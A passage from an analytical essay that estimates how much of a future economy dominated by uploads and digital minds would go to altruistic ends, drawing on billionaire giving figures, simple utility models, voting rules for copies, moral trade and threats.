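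Assadi puts Shulman's and Christiano's plans under defensive advantage, because altruists who compete now and spend later need a time when they can safely stop competing. If that time never comes, they might own half of everything and still have to spend it all on competing. In the formula, *k* would be high but *g*, the fraction they give away, would stay close to zero.

The expansion of the universe may eventually make defence easy. In tens of billions of years, it will have separated groups of galaxies so far that nothing can travel between them, so no group could attack another. Altruists who had settled a group by then would still have to deal with any rivals inside it, and they would need to have saved enough resources to be generous.

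## How much of the future's resources would go to others

Altruists who come to own most of the future's resources add to the altruistic share only by giving some away. In the formula, *g* is the fraction they give, and its middle value of 50% is made up. One argument is that *g* could be close to 100%, even for people who aren't especially altruistic, because very rich minds would run out of things to buy for themselves.

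### The abundance argument

Even a weak wish to help others could lead very rich people to give away almost everything. A woman benefits less from her fifth meal of the day than from her first, but each stranger she saves from starving benefits as much as the last. Once she is rich enough that another dollar would do more good, by her own standards, for a stranger than for herself, she gives away every extra dollar. Forethought expects decision-makers in an AI-automated economy to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, which could put them far past that point.

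Suppose a mind spends *s* units on itself and donates *d* units, and tries to make this total as large as possible:

satisfaction = ln(*s*) + 0.01 × *d*

If a mind values spending *s* units on itself at ln(*s*) and each unit it gives away at 0.01, then one more unit spent on itself adds about 1/*s*, which shrinks as *s* grows. A mind with 50 units gives nothing, because spending the last one on itself adds 0.02. At 100 units, spending and giving add the same amount. A richer mind keeps 100 units and donates the rest, so a mind with 10,000 units donates 99% of its wealth.

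The result depends on the shape of both terms. If giving also has logarithmic value, with a weight of *b*, the mind gives the same fraction, *b* / (1 + *b*), however rich it becomes. The table's third column uses *b* = 0.064. If both terms are linear, and the mind gets 0.02 units of value from each unit it keeps and 0.01 from each unit it gives, it never gives anything. All these numbers are illustrative.

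| Wealth | Given if only self-interest is logarithmic | Given if both are logarithmic | Given if both are linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 6% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 6% | 0% |

In the first case, a mind with a weaker wish to help would still give, but only once it had more resources. If each donated unit added 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the mind would keep its first 10,000 units and give away the rest, which would be 99% if it had a million.

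Giving could have logarithmic value for someone who mainly enjoys feeling generous, since a second hospital wing may not feel twice as good as the first. The same could be roughly true for someone who wants to help only people who already exist, because those people would eventually be rich too. The dictator game offers a little evidence. If people value both the money they keep and the money they give logarithmically, doubling the value of each gift shouldn't change how much they give, but if they value giving linearly, they should give more. Engel found an increase of about one percentage point, which is close to the logarithmic prediction, although people dividing $10 may just be following a fairness rule.

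Self-interest could also be linear in resources, as in Forethought's example of someone who collects galaxies. Others may want bigger monuments than their rivals have, and the rivals couldn't all succeed, however wealthy they became.

Linear self-interest may be more common among copied brains than among people. A human can't buy a thousand extra years of life, but an emulation can buy something similar by paying for faster hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect the gain from this to be almost proportional to the money spent until speeds approach the limits of the technology. A clan could also spend money on adding members. If each member keeps 100 units for itself, a clan of a billion gives nothing until it owns 100 billion units, and if its membership grows as fast as its wealth, it never has a surplus to give.

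### What billionaires do with their money

Forethought estimates that billionaires gave away about 6% of their income. Their total wealth was about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a return of 5% after inflation, and they gave away roughly $50 billion. If the abundance argument already applied at today's level of technology, they should be giving away most of their income.

The $50 billion is a rough guess. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that people worth more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so he attributes about a quarter of its gifts to them, or $40–50 billion. This assumes that billionaires give the same proportion of their wealth as the rest of the group, which the comparison was partly meant to test.

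Newer estimates of billionaires' wealth differ. Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026) reports a total of $20.1 trillion from the Forbes list of March 2026. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) counts more billionaires, 3,795, but only $15.1 trillion. Giving has probably risen too. According to Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle (2026), the 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation. The table shows what share of their income billionaires would be giving if their gifts worldwide had risen by the same percentage, or not at all.

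| Billionaires' gifts in a year | If they own $20.1 trillion | If they own $15.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| $67.5 billion | 6.7% | 8.9% |

So 6% is still a reasonable figure, but it probably overstates impartial altruism. Some of the top 50 donors' money went to universities and hospitals, which often serve people close to the donor. The list also counts pledges and gifts to donors' own foundations, so some of the money may not reach anyone for years (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports a forecast that billionaires will pass $6.6 trillion to spouses and children over the next decade, about ten times what they would give away at the current rate.

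MacAskill points out that the fraction given away looks much larger if one ignores savings. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, and he thinks gifts might be 20–50% of what they spend, though he says their consumption is hard to estimate. Nobody can save forever. If billionaires eventually divided their savings the way they divide their spending now, the share that went to others would be far above 6%. If they left the savings to their children, the share would depend on what the children did with the money.

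The abundance argument is hardest to reconcile with how much the richest billionaires give. By Altrata's figures, an average billionaire would earn about $200 million a year at a 5% return, and would keep about $187 million after giving away 6% of that. If $187 million a year were enough for anyone, and people gave away the rest, the 29 people worth more than $50 billion, who together own $4.1 trillion, would be giving away about $200 billion a year. That is three or four times the estimated giving of all billionaires combined. Some of them may plan to give later, and others may never feel that they have enough.

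Here too, a few people give far more than average. In an undated Forbes ranking republished by Graphic Online, 40% of the richest Americans had given away less than 1% of their wealth, while Warren Buffett had given $64.8 billion. According to Fortune (2026), MacKenzie Scott gave about $7 billion in 2025 alone, which would be at least a tenth of the estimated worldwide total.

### Three ways to divide the future

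The invented formula for the altruistic share left out everyone except strong altruists. The billionaire figure makes it possible to include the rest, if only crudely. Suppose that copies control all resources, that 1% of originals are strong altruists whose copies give away everything, and that everyone else gives away 6%. If all originals have equal shares, the altruistic share is

0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 6% = 6.9%

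The average would be the same if ten equally large clans or a single randomly chosen person owned everything, but the range of outcomes would be much wider.

| Who controls the resources | Possible altruistic shares |
|---|---|
| All originals equally | 6.9%, almost certainly |
| Ten equal clans | 6% (90% chance), 15% (9% chance), 25% or more (0.4% chance) |
| One controller | 6% (99% chance), 100% (1% chance) |

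A single controller wouldn't be a random person. If ruthless people were better at taking control, so that only 0.2% of possible controllers were strong altruists, the average share going to others would fall to 6.2%. The controller might also give less than 6%, since a dictator who fears rivals can always spend more on security.

Strong altruists supply one percentage point of the 6.9% and ordinary people supply almost six, so the total depends heavily on the 6% figure for ordinary people. Replacing that figure with MacAskill's 20–50% would raise the altruistic share to between 21% and 51%. The share would be close to 100% if the abundance argument worked for everyone, and 1% if ordinary people gave nothing to strangers.

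The next table applies results from earlier sections to the equal division. The 3% in its second row is a further assumption, made because a copying error that made everyone less altruistic would presumably reduce ordinary giving too.

| What happens | Strong altruists | Others give | Altruistic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1% | 6% | 6.9% |
| Copying makes everyone half an SD less altruistic | 0.24% | 3% | 3.2% |
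| Employers' choices slightly favour altruists (correlation +0.1) | 3.3% | 6% | 9.1% |
| Employers' choices slightly disfavour them (correlation −0.1) | 0.23% | 6% | 6.2% |
| Patient altruists outgrow everyone for ten steps | 60% | 6% | 62% |
| Fanatics who give nothing outgrow them for 40 steps | 0.003% | 0% | 0.003% |

In this formula, choosing slightly less altruistic people to copy lowers the altruistic share only slightly, because ordinary people's gifts make up for most of the loss. In the earlier formula, which left out those gifts, the same change cut the share by three-quarters.

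Low wages could reduce giving much more. If copies earned only 1% more than their running costs and gave away the same fractions of that surplus, they would give about 0.07% of their income. The abundance argument assumes that minds are rich, but in Hanson's scenario most copies are poor. Investors would have the money to spare, and many of them might never have been scanned.

### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

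The law could prevent a few clans from taking control just by multiplying. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes one vote for each original biological person, however many copies she has. If the scan destroys her brain, her upload inherits her vote and her rights. If the upload then makes a thousand duplicates, they all share that vote. An original who is still alive shares her vote with her copies too. Society would need further rules for splitting the vote. Dearnaley thinks this system would satisfy people's sense of fairness, while denying uploads any rights would anger the uploads as much as it would anyone else.

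Suppose one of three people makes a billion copies of herself. If every mind had a vote, her clan would win every election. Under Dearnaley's rule, the clan would have a third of the votes. It could still own nearly everything, so the rule would produce something like the equal division only if voters also taxed and redistributed wealth. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a mind like Emma, whose makers combined scans of thousands of volunteers.

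Shulman and Bostrom show how badly existing rules would work for minds that multiply quickly. A government might pay each of ten billion people a basic income of $10,000 a year. If a million digital minds joined the scheme and doubled in number every month, there would be about a trillion of them after 20 months. Dividing the same budget equally would then give everyone less than $100 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not a person.

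Distributing income according to how much each recipient would benefit would be even worse for humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They see only two ways to protect human income: favouring humans over digital minds with equal or greater needs, or limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce.

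They suggest testing such limits by asking whether people would accept them for themselves. If parents could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably require permits, or a deposit large enough to support each child. A person who could duplicate herself might have to share one vote with her duplicates.

This resembles Dearnaley's voting rule, but he would also divide the original's moral worth among her copies, so a billion of them together would count as much as one person. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. On that principle, a government could give each copy a billionth of a vote but couldn't treat its pain as a billionth as important as an ordinary person's.

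Voters would also need some altruism for such rules to help outsiders. Copies who vote themselves an income could reduce poverty among copies without caring about anyone else.

### Whether a small share could produce most of the good

Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. He thinks that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and that self-interested people have little reason to create as many happy people as they can. They might instead fill most of the universe with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival but get no joy from it.

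For the claim to hold, altruists would have to produce more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else. With 7% of resources, they would need only about 13 times as much. Shulman and Bostrom's account of digital minds makes such ratios conceivable, since these minds could need far fewer resources than people, think faster and enjoy life more. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers of digital minds could make the best pleasures as strong as the worst pains. If the minds altruists created needed a tenth of the resources and had lives ten times as good, altruists would get 100 times as much value per unit of resources.

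Christiano's claim is less likely to be true in Hanson's economy, because employers there would create enormous numbers of copies just to make money. If those copies found their lives worth living, the employers would have produced a vast and fairly happy population without intending to. People who see no value in creating more happy lives could also reject the claim, since they wouldn't value most of what the altruists did with their 1%.

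Ben West gives a different reason for optimism in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*. West, who credits the idea to an anonymous acquaintance, thinks people are mostly lazy, not evil. They cause suffering when that is the easiest way to get what they want, so a little concern for others is enough to prevent it once a kinder way is easy enough. Factory farms exist because people like cheap meat, and if meat grown without animals became cheaper, hardly anyone would pay extra for the cruel kind. Some shoppers already pay more for chocolate made without slave labour, and nobody seems to seek out chocolate made with it.

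Under the rule used earlier, someone helps if *w* × *R* > *C*. West expects technology to reduce the cost *C* until even a tiny weight *w* is enough. If the weight *w* is 0.01 and the benefit *R* to a stranger is 100, people will help whenever the cost is below 1.

Commenters on West's essay questioned whether kindness would be the lazy option. Someone who wanted a realistic fantasy game might fill it with conscious characters and let them suffer. People might also spread wild animals to other planets out of a misguided love of nature. Calling factory farming lazy may also be too generous, since people put effort into redesigning chicken housing to give each bird less room.

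West expects machines without any experiences to replace suffering workers, because farm work doesn't seem to need consciousness. Another commenter objected that if engineers can copy a brain before they can design an equally capable machine, the easiest worker to make could be a conscious one. Editing the copy might remove the suffering, the commenter added, but employers would have to choose to do it.

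### Gains from trade between people with different values

Altruists could also pay other people to behave better. As a made-up example, suppose altruists own 1% of everything, and selfish owners use the other 99% to run digital workers in miserable conditions. If decent conditions would cost those owners 0.1% of their resources, altruists could cover the whole bill with about a tenth of their own wealth, which would improve life for nearly every worker in the universe.

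Forethought calls deals between people with different values moral trade. These deals work best when the two sides want different things. For example, most people might be content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible and doesn't care where they live. If the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Groups can also benefit from trade when they differ in how much risk they will accept. Sometimes they can share the same resources. If one group wants happy minds and the other wants wise ones, they can create minds that are both.

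Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between people and digital minds that can get far more well-being from them.

| Resources for people | Resources for digital minds | How someone who wants the most total well-being would rate it | How an ordinary person might rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Very poor | Best |
| 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as the best | At least 90% as good as the best |

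The compromise works because people's wants are quickly satisfied in such a rich world. Getting both sides to keep it would be harder, especially once digital minds vastly outnumber people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. They acknowledge that designing minds' preferences to guarantee their consent raises its own ethical problem.

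Trade could also increase the amount of resources that altruists control. People whose wants are quickly satisfied might sell their claims to distant galaxies to people whose wants grow in proportion to their wealth. Forethought guesses that altruists would be roughly ten times as common among these buyers as in the general population. If altruists are 1% of everyone, they might end up with about 10% of what the buyers own. These trades might have to happen early, though, because someone who would sell a galaxy for a comfortable life today might want to keep it once she is comfortable.

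Trade achieves much less when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but pray to different gods. They may have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Two altruists might agree that the best future contains the most happiness and still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them. This hardly matters with today's technology, because both would start by curing diseases. But if they had enough power to design new minds, each might see the other's ideal future as a waste of galaxies. If strong altruists controlled 1% of the future's resources and split it equally among ten such visions, each group would control 0.1%.

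Forethought doubts that better reasoning would settle these disagreements. If morality is a matter of preference, people who think for longer may still prefer different things. If there are moral facts, more people might come to believe them, but the truth could seem so strange that few would want to act on it.

### Threats

People who care about others are vulnerable to threats. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she can use those resources for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Altruists may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their wealth even if nobody carried out a threat.

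MacAskill shows how much damage threats could do if carried out. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to do the worst things possible and the other 99% to do the best. If good and bad things have equal weight, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of what it could have been. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. MacAskill estimates that suffering and other bad things deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things, which would make the future worth 89% to 95% of what it could have been.

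Most countries already outlaw blackmail, but he isn't sure that a law could reliably prevent this kind of threat. Someone who asks a friend for money and truthfully says they will be sad without it is also using the friend's concern for them, and nobody wants to make that a crime.

### What MacAskill's 5–10% measures

In his book *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The possibility of trade and other arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* persuaded him to raise the estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%.

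The figure measures value, while the similar 6.9% calculated above measures resources. MacAskill compares the future with one that goes better than 99.99% of the outcomes he considers possible. An expected value of 7% could mean that the future is certain to be 7% as good as that one, or that it has a 7% chance of being that good and a 93% chance of being worth nothing.

The future could have high value even if only a small share of resources went to altruistic ends, if altruists used that share to buy decent conditions for everyone. But if people devoted everything they owned to filling other planets with wild animals, sincerely believing that this was good, the altruistic share would be 100%, and the future's value could still be below zero if most of those animals led miserable lives.
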